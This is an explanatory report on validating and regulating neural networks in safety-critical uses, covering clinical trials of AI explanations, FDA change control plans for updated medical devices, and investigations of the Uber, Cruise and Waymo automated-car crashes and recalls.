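In the first two trials, most of the benefit came from the model's prediction, and the explanation's added benefit was too small to distinguish from chance. The fetal-age model alone had an average error of only 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better to copy it. Explanations made them slightly more confident but did not significantly change how often they relied on the model when it was better than they were and ignored it when it was worse. Some clinicians did worse with explanations, and the researchers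 could not predict which ones from what they knew about them beforehand.

The dermatologists' improvement was statistically significant, but on average each person got about half an image more right. Thirty-four improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. They saw the same images in both phases, and the explanations always came in the second, so some of the gain may have come from seeing the images again.

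The radiologists' gain looks larger. Step-by-step reasoning raised their accuracy by 7.2 points over a bare answer. But asking GPT-4 for its reasoning also slightly improved its diagnoses, from 75% to 80% correct. When Spitzer and colleagues compared only cases where the model was equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect, although this left out cases where it might have mattered most. When both diagnosis and explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice about as often with reasoning (30.4%) as with a bare answer (30.6%). With a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, they followed wrong advice 80% of the time. Written reasoning gives an argument for a diagnosis but need not describe the calculation that produced it, and the same doubt applies to the written reasoning of some driving models.

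Other evidence is similarly mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* counted 13 studies of performance, of which five found that explanations helped, six found no effect and two found harm. Only one of the best studies in Ud Din and colleagues' review was a real-time hospital deployment. In that study, 45 emergency physicians saw Grad-CAM maps and did not change their diagnoses.

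Clinicians' opinions are much more favourable than these results. Of 33 studies in the review that measured trust, 24 found that explanations increased it. Only six studies directly tested safety, for example by including cases that the AI had got wrong. Two found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians accepted 86% of the deliberately wrong answers. Both studies that found a benefit used explanations designed to slow the clinician down or to present competing arguments. Those two results are encouraging, but six studies are few, and the reviewers rated 31 of the 51 studies as having a high risk of bias.

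More trust can raise average accuracy while making the doctor less useful as a safeguard. Suppose a network is right for 900 of 1,000 patients and a doctor alone for 800. If the explanation persuades the doctor to copy every answer, accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, but the doctor no longer catches any of the network's 100 mistakes. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports a similar effect among people without medical training. Explanations made them more accurate at judging moles, largely because they deferred to the AI.

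### Interpretable models, validation or fault-finding

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use only models designed to be interpretable. An explanation added afterwards is a simplified copy of the network. If the copy always matched the network, nobody would need the network, so the copy must sometimes be wrong, and the user cannot tell when.

*An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* describes a model that diagnoses diabetic eye disease by scoring small patches of the retina and adding up the scores. If three patches contribute 2.1, 0.3 and −0.4, the total is 2.0, and a doctor can see on a map where the evidence came from. The map shows the same scores that produce the diagnosis, so it always matches the calculation. However, each score still comes from a network whose workings nobody can interpret, and the test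 involved only six ophthalmologists, three of whom co-wrote the paper.

Interpretability need not reduce accuracy much. Chanda and colleagues' model had a balanced accuracy of 76.9% on images from outside sources, against 77.1% for an ordinary network. But to reach that accuracy they added an output trained partly on images without explanations, which may loosen the link between the features the model names and its diagnosis. Even an explanation that faithfully reflects a model's reasoning has to change what the doctor does to be useful, and the explanations from Nicolson and colleagues' model, which was also interpretable by design, made no significant difference.

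Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues would rely on validation instead. They argue, in work that Nicolson and colleagues cite, that thorough testing inside and outside the original hospitals achieves the aims of explainability more directly. The COVID-19 networks support this, since their scores on the other dataset were enough to reject them without any map. Medicine also accepts some drugs because trials show that they work, although nobody fully understands how. But a network that relies on a shortcut common to all the test hospitals will pass. Adding images from the same few hospitals does not help much, just as Daedalean learned little about new runways from more frames of the same airport.

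Explanations can be more useful to developers, who have time to test what a map suggests. A developer who sees a highlighted side marker can remove it from the image and run the network again. If the map was misleading, the developer loses only some time, whereas a doctor who trusts a wrong map may harm a patient. EASA's distinction between explanations for engineers and explanations for pilots fits this difference.

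But maps do not reveal every fault. Nicolson and colleagues cite research in which explanations failed to reveal misleading correlations. A side marker is easy to notice because it appears in one spot in the image and is obviously not a disease. A shortcut based on the sharpness or contrast of the whole image is harder to notice because a map cannot show it as a single spot, and a map that highlights the lungs would look reassuring even if the network were using that shortcut.

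Developers can check their data for such shortcuts before they train a diagnostic network. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that respond only to one property, such as sharpness. If such a network can separate COVID-19 images from the others, the dataset contains that shortcut. The researchers found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in one widely available dataset and neither in three that medical professionals had assembled. Janizek told the Allen School (2021), his department at the University of Washington, that the usual corrections do not work when a shortcut matches the diagnosis perfectly. Better data collection is therefore the more reliable remedy.

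The evidence favours relying mainly on validation to show that a network is safe, and using explanations to identify possible faults for developers to test. Interpretable designs make those faults easier to test for and are worth using where they perform as well as other designs. A developer who claims that an explanation protects patients should have to show, in a trial that includes wrong network outputs, that clinicians catch more of these errors with the explanation than without it.

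### Looking inside the network and proving explanations

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what the parts of a network compute. Researchers look for internal activity that tracks some feature of the input, then change that activity and see what happens to the output. NASA's engineers did something similar on a tiny scale when they changed the F-15 network's weights one at a time to find the cause of its roll oscillation.

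In an X-ray network, a researcher could look for activity that tracks the source hospital, suppress it and measure how much the diagnoses change. This could expose a shortcut that has no location in the picture. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem would not rule out this test, because its evidence comes from changing the network and not from attributions alone. But a large network may hold the same information in several places, so suppressing it in one place could leave the shortcut working. There is also little clinical evidence. The most similar methods in Ud Din and colleagues' review relate predictions to concepts that people understand, and only six of the 51 studies used them.

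Formal verification can give an explanation a guarantee. In Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, the user chooses a picture and a dangerous alternative to the network's answer, such as a 60 km/h sign instead of a stop sign. A program ranks the pixels by how strongly they affect the choice between the two. A verifier then checks whether changing the highest-ranked pixels by up to a set amount, in any combination, could bring the scores level. The guarantee holds if

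lowest possible score for "stop" > highest possible score for "60".

The program searches for the largest set of top-ranked pixels that passes the check. In an example with 16 pixels, the check fails for all 16 and for the top eight but succeeds for the top four, and further checks show that the top five are the largest set that passes. Each check roughly halves the remaining possibilities, so a picture with 50,000 pixels needs only about 16 checks.

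For an X-ray, an engineer could select the pixels of the side marker and allow them to take any value. A proof that the diagnosis stays the same would rule out the marker as a shortcut for that image, which no saliency map can do. Wang and colleagues tested their method on digits, letters, road signs and images for guiding a taxiing aircraft, but not on medical images. Their basic condition compares only two answers, so a third could score higher than both unless the user adds another condition. The proof also holds only while every other pixel stays the same. A shortcut based on sharpness involves the whole image, so the verifier would have to let thousands of pixels vary at once, and verification is hardest in such cases.

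## Medical devices that change after approval

The COVID-19 networks failed when researchers tested them on X-rays from other hospitals. A network can fail in the same way in the hospital where it is already used, because the hospital changes over time. Its maker can retrain it, but the tests that supported its approval were done with the old weights. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, has responded by letting makers get some changes approved in advance.

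### Why a frozen network goes out of date

Drift is a change in the data a network receives after training. Sometimes this happens because the mix of patients changes. Suppose a network detects 90% of people who have a disease (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 90% of people who don't (its specificity). In a specialist clinic, 200 of every 1,000 patients have the disease. The network flags 180 of them and 80 healthy people, so 69% of its positive results are right. If family doctors then refer more people, and only 50 in every 1,000 have the disease, the network flags 45 of them and 95 healthy people. Only 32% of its positive results are now right, although its sensitivity and specificity haven't changed.

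New scanners cause drift too, because they can alter the sharpness and contrast of every image. Changes in medical practice can also cause it. Fibresolve, a program that looks for a lung disease in CT scans, detects only 11.8% of cases in patients whose lung capacity is still good. Suppose it detects half of the other cases. If doctors begin scanning people earlier, and these mild cases grow from a fifth of the total to half, its overall sensitivity falls from about 42% to 31%.

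### A plan approved in advance

A device maker normally has to apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. Under a December 2022 law, the maker does not need to apply again if the change follows a predetermined change control plan that the FDA authorised with the device. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what such a plan should contain, and the current edition is the one the FDA reissued in August 2025. Both editions are recommendations, so a maker may propose another approach that satisfies the law.

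The rules behind the guidance changed in February 2026, when new quality-system requirements based on the international standard ISO 13485 took effect. The FDA considers them substantially similar to the old ones. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* lists separate guidance on change plans for all medical devices among the agency's priorities for 2026.

A plan has three parts. The first describes the changes, which should be few, specific and testable. A maker might propose to retrain the network on more data, accept images from another brand of scanner, or improve results for a patient group that was scarce in the original data. The maker also states how often updates will happen, whether software will install them automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The device must keep its intended use.

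Next comes the protocol for making and testing each change. It covers four things:

- **Data:** how the maker will collect and label new cases, and keep test cases away from the developers.
- **Retraining:** which parts of the network may change, and what prompts a retraining, such as observed drift.
- **Evaluation:** which measurements the maker will take, and what results the new version must achieve.
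- **Release:** how the maker will install the update, inform users and monitor the results.

If a new version fails its tests for a reason the maker can't resolve, the maker must record the failure and not release that version. The FDA also suggests a table that links every planned change to its methods. The table restores some traceability, as EASA's W-shaped process does.

The last part is an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination, because two changes that are harmless separately may interact. For example, a maker might lower the threshold for a positive result to catch more cases, and also add a scanner whose noisier images raise the network's scores. Together, these changes could produce far more false alarms than either would alone.

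The FDA gives hypothetical cases to show which changes a plan does not cover. In one, a maker retrains a patient monitor to detect more crises and finds that it can now also predict them. The maker may not advertise this ability without a new application, because the plan had no method for testing predictions. In another, a maker retrains ventilator software as planned but has to use a different standard for what counts as a right answer, which also requires a new application.

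### Fibresolve's first update

Fibresolve helps doctors to diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring of the lungs with no known cause, before they resort to a biopsy. The program reports only whether a scan suggests IPF, without marking any part of the image. The FDA authorised it in 2024. In November 2025 the FDA (2025) cleared a version with a change plan, which allows the maker, Imvaria, to do three things:

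- change the network's architecture;
- train it on new data;
- add inputs such as age, sex and lung-function tests, while keeping the CT scan.

Each new version must be "non-inferior" to the one before, by the same statistical standards as in the original application. If Imvaria departs from the plan in a way that changes the intended use or could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, it must apply again. Selling the changed device without a new application would be illegal. A version designed to detect a different disease would therefore need a new review.

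The FDA's public summary doesn't define "non-inferior" in numbers. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, supply the missing limits. The team, which includes Imvaria's chief executive, describes the first update, which adds a second network that also uses age, sex and lung capacity. The maker had to show that sensitivity and specificity had each fallen by less than 10 percentage points, and that they were still above 30% and 80%. Both versions assessed the same 300 patients:

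| | Original | Update | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with IPF detected | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Patients without IPF cleared | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The update passed because even the lower ends of the intervals are well above −10. Whether it improved anything is less clear. The versions disagreed on only 10 patients, and the figures in the table imply that the update was right about 8 of them. If each version were equally likely to be right when they disagreed, a split at least that uneven would occur about 11% of the time.

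The 10-point margin is generous. Given enough test patients, an update that reduced sensitivity from 41% to 32% could pass, even though it would miss 9 more of every 100 people with IPF. Small losses could also add up if Imvaria compared each version only with the previous one. Three updates that each lost 3 points would produce the same 9-point drop. The FDA's guidance addresses this by recommending a comparison with both the original and the latest version.

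The 300 test patients came from two American centres and belonged to a collection dating from 2005 to 2018. They had already been used in the main study of the original version. Reusing them makes the comparison between versions precise, but Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that it is not a new independent validation. With each reuse, developers also learn more about which designs suit these particular patients. A fixed set of old scans also cannot reveal drift, which is one of the main reasons to update a network.

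### An average can hide a loss

Suppose 1,000 patients have a disease, and 100 of them belong to a minority whose scans look slightly different. The old version of a network detects 80% of cases in both groups. The new one has trained on more data, mostly from the majority:

| | Majority (900) | Minority (100) | All (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version detects | 720 (80%) | 80 (80%) | 800 (80%) |
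| New version detects | 765 (85%) | 60 (60%) | 825 (82.5%) |

Overall sensitivity rises by 2.5 points, so the update would pass a test based on the average. But the network now misses 40 people in the minority instead of 20.

The maker can look for this by testing each group separately, as the FDA recommends, but small groups give weak evidence. If the test set contains only ten minority patients with the disease, the number detected would be expected to fall from eight to six, a difference that could easily be chance. Fibresolve's results have the same limitation. When the researchers left out three categories of lung disease that earlier studies often exclude, the update's specificity was 88% and the original's 89%, a difference of one patient. This is not evidence of harm, but the comparison was too small to rule out a real loss.

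A maker who wants to protect a minority group therefore has to recruit enough people from that group for the test set. Enlarging the test set while keeping each group's share the same helps much less.

### When the network's advice changes the data

Retraining is riskier when the new data come from hospitals that already use the network. Suppose 100 patients have a disease and the network flags 80 of them. Doctors order a biopsy for everyone it flags but for only a tenth of the others, so they find 2 of the 20 cases it missed. The hospital's records now list 82 patients with the disease, of whom the network flagged 80, so its sensitivity appears to be 98% when it is actually 80%.

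The records list the other 18 patients as healthy. If the maker retrains the network on these records, it learns to classify scans like theirs as normal and becomes more likely to miss similar patients. This creates a feedback loop in which the network's mistakes become part of the data that should have corrected them.

Good advice can cause the same problem. Suppose a hospital monitor gives 100 correct warnings that a patient is about to get worse, and prompt treatment prevents 60 of these crises. If the maker counts every warning without a later crisis as a false alarm, retraining to reduce false alarms will teach the monitor not to issue the warnings that helped prevent those 60 crises.

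The remedy is to determine the right answer independently of the network. In the biopsy example, if doctors had chosen the tenth at random, the 2 cases they found would represent about 20, and the maker could estimate the true sensitivity of 80%, though only roughly. Few patients would accept a biopsy for the sake of statistics, so the hospital might instead follow a random sample of patients for a year. The FDA's 2024 guidance addresses the problem indirectly, by suggesting that makers consider whether errors in their reference diagnoses are correlated with the device's errors.

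### Changes that nobody approves one by one

The guidance also covers devices that update themselves in the field, which the FDA calls continuous learning. The agency will consider plans for automatic changes, including changes that differ between hospitals or patients. It recommends that makers set boundaries on what the software may change and discuss the plan with the agency before applying. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* states that a plan is "not blanket permission for autonomous learning".

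The FDA doesn't appear to have announced any authorised device that learns continuously. In all the guidance's hypothetical examples, the manufacturer tests a new version before releasing it, and Imvaria did the same. This is offline learning repeated at intervals, which avoids the instability NASA encountered when a network learned in flight.

Testing also limits how fast a medical network can safely learn. Measuring a sensitivity of about 50% to within 10 points takes roughly 96 patients with the disease. A hospital that diagnoses 20 such patients a year would need almost five years to test one version adapted to its own scanner. Software could retrain that version every night, but nobody would know whether each change had helped. Automatic updates are easier to justify when predictions can be checked quickly and often, as with predictions of blood sugar a few minutes ahead.

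### How devices have done in use

By June 2026 the FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Most reached the market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

Few AI medical devices have a change plan. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans*, examined 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them, or 5.4%, had a plan, according to Eglovitch (2026) in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. Dabek and colleagues call this a possible missed opportunity and suspect unidentified barriers. The low number is probably due in part to the final guidance appearing only in December 2024. A maker without a plan can still update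 a device by applying again, so the figure does not show how many networks are going out of date.

The public often can't see what a plan permits. Public documents listed the planned changes for 90% of the plans and described the testing protocol for 83%, but only 72% of the plans had public documents covering all the elements the researchers looked for. Even a summary that covers all of them may omit important numbers, as Fibresolve's did.

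Recall data suggest that the first version of a device deserves as much concern as later ones. MedTech Dive describes an August 2025 study of 950 AI devices authorised up to November 2024. Sixty of them, about 6%, accounted for 182 recalls. The most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement, followed by delay or loss of function. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, which suggests problems that testing before sale might have caught.

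Devices without clinical validation were more likely to be recalled, and the study's lead author, Tinglong Dai, said the "vast majority" of recalled devices had not been through clinical trials. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* connects this to the 510(k) procedure, which does not require prospective testing on patients. The study can't prove that trials would have prevented the recalls, since companies that run trials may also be more careful in other ways. Some recalls may have had causes other than a neural network, because ordinary software can also fail or run slowly.

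Recalls are also a poor measure of drift, because somebody has to notice a problem first, and a network that gradually detects fewer tumours produces no error message. The FDA expects makers with a change plan to monitor performance, and in September 2025 it asked for advice on measuring how AI devices perform in real use. Congress has since told the agency to report whether it needs new legal powers for this. The question is becoming more urgent with generative AI. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI that also covers monitoring after sale.

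### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act includes a similar exemption. High-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices, must pass a conformity assessment before sale and another after any substantial modification. Changes that the maker defined and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how precisely the maker must define these changes, and that its idea of a substantial modification has no direct equivalent in the EU's separate rules for medical devices. A maker could therefore satisfy one set of rules and still have to justify the same update under the other. The American guidance gives makers much more detail about what to submit.

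The Act is more direct about feedback loops. If a high-risk system keeps learning after sale, Article 15 requires its developer to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs, and to take measures against any loops that remain. This is a legal duty, whereas the FDA's suggestion about correlated errors is only advice. But the article doesn't specify a method or an acceptable amount of bias, so a developer would still have to devise something like the random follow-up described above.

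Neither provision binds makers of medical devices yet. The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2027 as the date for AI in such products, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it by up to a year. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of device regulators has finalised common principles for countries that want change plans of their own.

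## Automated cars: evidence from crashes and mileage

Makers of automated cars update their software much more often than makers of medical devices do, and in the United States no federal agency has to approve a new version before it goes on the road. Unlike the evidence about medical devices, the evidence about these cars includes detailed public investigations of crashes and hundreds of millions of miles driven with nobody at the wheel.

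An automated car has to detect what is around it, predict how each object will move, and plan a path. Neural networks usually do much of the detection and prediction, while ordinary code determines how the car responds to their outputs. A crash can result from a fault in the networks, in the code, or in how the company runs the car.

### Tempe, 2018

On 18 March 2018, a test car killed a woman who was crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. NTSB's *Highway Accident Report*, from the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes the car as a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system. The woman was pushing a bicycle, and the car was travelling at about 44 mph. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its mind about what she was:

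| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
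| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time Uber's software changed the pedestrian's label, it discarded the record of where she had been. If the sensors place someone 30 feet to the left of the car's path, and half a second later 27.5 feet, the software can calculate that she is moving at 5 feet per second and will reach the path in another 5.5 seconds. If her label changes between the two measurements, the software treats the second as the first sighting of a new object, and it can't calculate a speed from a single position. Uber's software then relied on the new label, assuming that unknown objects stay still and that vehicles and bicycles follow their lane.

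The perception software erred by never classifying her as a pedestrian. NTSB investigators do not say which parts of it were neural networks, but sorting objects into classes is a typical job for one. They attribute the error partly to the specification, which did not cover people crossing outside crosswalks. Discarding the history was a separate design decision and a more serious mistake, because designers should expect an object's classification to change. Regardless of its class, the object was moving sideways towards the car's lane. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was still 243 feet away and could have stopped in about 95 feet with the braking Uber allowed.

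The software's rules for emergencies then made the crash worse. When the software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed braking for one second, because Uber worried that false alarms would cause violent braking. It gave the operator no alert during that second. After the delay, it was designed to brake hard only if that would prevent the collision altogether, and otherwise to slow down gradually. The car hit her at 39 mph. If it had reached the maximum braking Uber allowed as soon as the software detected the danger, it would have hit her at about 18 mph.

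The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. With Volvo's braking on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The companies had the braking switched off because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands, but Uber had not replaced the protection it removed.

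That left the operator to prevent the crash. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before impact. She had spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also blamed Uber, which had cut the crew from two people to one and rarely checked the recordings of its operators. Fortune (2019) reported that the test unit had no separate safety division or formal safety plan.

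Uber's fleet had already driven this route about 50,000 times. After the crash, the company changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, and to brake hard even when braking can only make a collision less severe. Fortune reports that Uber claims the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. This is a necessary test of the repair, but it covers only one known crash.

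### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over and dragged her roughly 20 feet. Cruise (2024) filed investigation reports with a California regulator, including a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combines the timelines in these reports and disputes some of their conclusions.

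One dispute is whether the car could have avoided hitting her. Almost two seconds before the Nissan and the pedestrian collided, the car's software had predicted paths for them that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for that possibility. After they collided, it tracked her only intermittently. She entered the car's lane about 21.5 feet ahead, 0.78 seconds before the car hit her, and the car sent its first braking command half a second after she entered the lane.

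Exponent concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted to the Nissan's crash, and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too. Koopman replies that, by Exponent's own figures, braking as soon as she entered the lane would have avoided her. The margin was very small. Stopping from 18.4 mph in 21.5 feet takes a deceleration of about 0.53 g if the brakes act at once, and 0.84 g after a delay of 0.3 seconds, close to the limit of ordinary tyres. Koopman's stronger point is that the car could have slowed earlier. It had been speeding up towards an occupied crosswalk because a neural network predicted that the pedestrian would be gone in time.

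Exponent's account of the dragging is more useful for judging the design, because several separate mistakes had to combine:

1. Just before impact, the lidar (a laser scanner) could see only the woman's raised leg. The software misjudged her position and recorded a side impact instead of a frontal one.
2. After a frontal impact the car would have stayed where it was, but the rule for this kind of side impact was to pull over to the outermost lane.
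3. The car was already in the outermost lane. A mislabelled lane edge in its map made the software decide that it still had to move.

The car would have stayed still if it had got the first or third step right, or if a rule had required it to wait for a person's approval before moving after it may have hit someone. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already dragging the pedestrian. According to Exponent, the unstable classification of the pedestrian did not cause the dragging, because the collision software treats any object that isn't a vehicle as a possible pedestrian.

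Pulling over was meant to be the safe fallback, but it failed because the situation it was designed for no longer existed. NASA's F-15 team had worried about a similar problem, whether its fallback could control the aircraft at the moment of switching. A much simpler check limited the harm in Cruise's case. The woman's body made one wheel slip, and the car stopped when the software detected that the wheels were turning unequally. Koopman notes that it might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

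Cruise then mishandled its response, first rating the crash as minor. By the next morning more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, but the company did not mention it in its first meetings with state and federal regulators. It relied on a video to show the dragging, and connection problems may have kept some regulators from seeing it properly. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October.

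Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), which covered all 950 copies of its driverless software, estimated that the fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise had driven just over 5 million miles. At those rates, a fleet would have a 61% to 95% chance of driving 5 million miles without such a collision, so road testing was unlikely to find the fault beforehand. It also could not easily confirm the repair, which by the 3/*n* rule would take 30 million to 300 million miles without a recurrence. Cruise searched its old driving data and ran simulations to find out when the fault could recur, and installed the update first in cars with a human supervisor.

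### Waymo's record

The strongest evidence in favour of automated cars comes from Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It publishes how many fewer crashes its cars had than human drivers would have had over the same distance, in numbers and percentages, and the counts follow from those:

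| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99%) |

The intervals here treat the human rate as exact and each Waymo count as a Poisson variable, the usual model for rare independent events. For example, if Waymo's true rate meant an average of 8.8 serious crashes over this distance, Waymo would have three or fewer only 2.5% of the time. Since 8.8 is 15% of the 58 expected at the human rate, the reduction is probably at least 85%. Ignoring uncertainty in the human rate makes little difference, because that rate comes from billions of miles.

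A bigger question is whether the human crash rate is the right benchmark. Waymo's researchers started with police reports and mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates, counting only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways, and then made several adjustments.

The researchers count crashed vehicles per mile, rather than crashes per mile, to compare human drivers and Waymo cars on the same basis. If two human drivers hit each other after driving 100 miles each, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A Waymo car that crashes after 100 miles has the same record as either driver.

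Waymo weights the human crash rate by where its own cars drive, because crash rates vary by location. For example, if people crash 6 times per million miles downtown and 2 times in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown, their average is 2.8 crashes per million miles. A taxi service that does 70% of its driving downtown should be compared with a human rate of 4.8.

**Unreported crashes.** Companies must report even minor contact involving an automated car, while US officials estimate that 32% of human injury crashes are not reported to police. Waymo therefore divides the reported human injury-crash rate by 0.68 to account for them. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not adjust the human rates for airbag deployments or serious-injury crashes.

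These choices are reasonable, and no plausible error in them would remove a difference this large. Waymo produced the comparison, but it used crash reports required by law, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. The figures do not account for the time of day, although people crash more often late at night, and the human average includes drunk drivers and old cars. In an insurance study that Waymo cites, covering 25 million miles, its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than the general population and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, so newer cars explain little of the gap.

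The improvement also varies with the type of crash. Waymo's cars had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with about 93 expected at the human rate. Rear-end crashes fell by only 48%, from 169 to 88. The totals include crashes that other drivers caused.

Waymo's crash record reflects its whole service, including the maps, several kinds of sensor, remote staff and the choice of where to operate, rather than a neural network alone. It also combines many versions of the software, because each version would have too few crashes to compare separately. The record is therefore good evidence that Waymo's way of working has produced safe cars, but weaker evidence about the latest version.

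### Deaths

Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison of fatal crashes. By the 3/*n* rule, even if a fleet had no fatal crashes in 271 million miles, the upper bound on its rate would be about 1.1 per 100 million miles. Americans have about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, so that record would only just rule out the human average. That average is also the wrong comparison, because it includes freeways and country roads. If human drivers on Waymo's streets had half that rate, the fleet would need to drive about 500 million miles without a fatal crash to rule out their rate.

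The fall in serious injuries is a good reason to expect fewer deaths, but deaths may not fall too. A car could prevent most ordinary collisions and still have a rare fault that kills. Cruise's cars had a rare fault that made a pedestrian's injuries much worse. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they cover only crashes that human drivers had, so they don't show whether the software would have new kinds of crashes.

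### School buses and software fixes

Crash counts also miss dangerous behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 cars, according to Wilson (2026) in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*, because they could pass a stopped school bus that had its red lights flashing. Waymo reported no collisions in its recall filing, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its*. Waymo had already finished installing a fix in November.

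Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) describes a new inquiry by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, into whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and those in Atlanta recorded six. It also reports Waymo's statement that it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026.

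NHTSA has not yet reached a conclusion, and the fact that most of the violations came after the fix does not prove that the fix had no effect. Suppose Waymo's cars committed 10 violations before the fix, the fix halved the rate of violations per bus, and the cars then met three times as many buses. They would commit 15 more violations, 60% of the total. But a fix that leaves half the violations would still be a poor one when the defect endangers children.

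This failure is harder to excuse than Cruise's because the situation is common and easy to stage. If a car wrongly passes one stopped bus in 1,000, about 3,000 encounters without a violation would show that a new version does better. Waymo says it evaluates every candidate release against acceptance criteria for the vehicle, its driving behaviour and its operation. Its public description omits the thresholds and the method used to test the school-bus fix, so outsiders cannot tell whether the tests were too few, too easy or too similar to the incidents that prompted them.

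Medical-device makers with a change plan must state in advance what results an update has to achieve. A carmaker in the United States normally sets that standard itself, and NHTSA intervenes after something goes wrong on the road.

### What the road standards ask

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the San Francisco crash. By the oldest of the main road standards, then, nothing had failed. Four documents now divide up the problem:

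| Standard | Subject | What it asks of a network that detects pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Harm caused by faults in electrical and electronic systems | Developers must prevent or detect faults in the computer and code that run it, such as a memory error that alters a weight |
| ISO 21448 | Harm caused when the system works as built but is not good enough, or when people foreseeably misuse it | Developers must look for conditions in which it misses people, and reduce the risk from them |
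| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI components in road vehicles | Developers must set safety requirements for the network and its data, test against them and monitor it in use |
| UL 4600 | The safety case for a whole autonomous vehicle | The maker must argue, with evidence, that the car is acceptably safe even though the network makes mistakes |

ISO 26262 grades each hazard from A to D, with D the strictest, by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and whether the driver could still control the car. When there is no driver, the last factor can do little to lower the grade. The standard works well for the code around a network, but a network that misses a pedestrian because of its training has no fault as the standard defines it.

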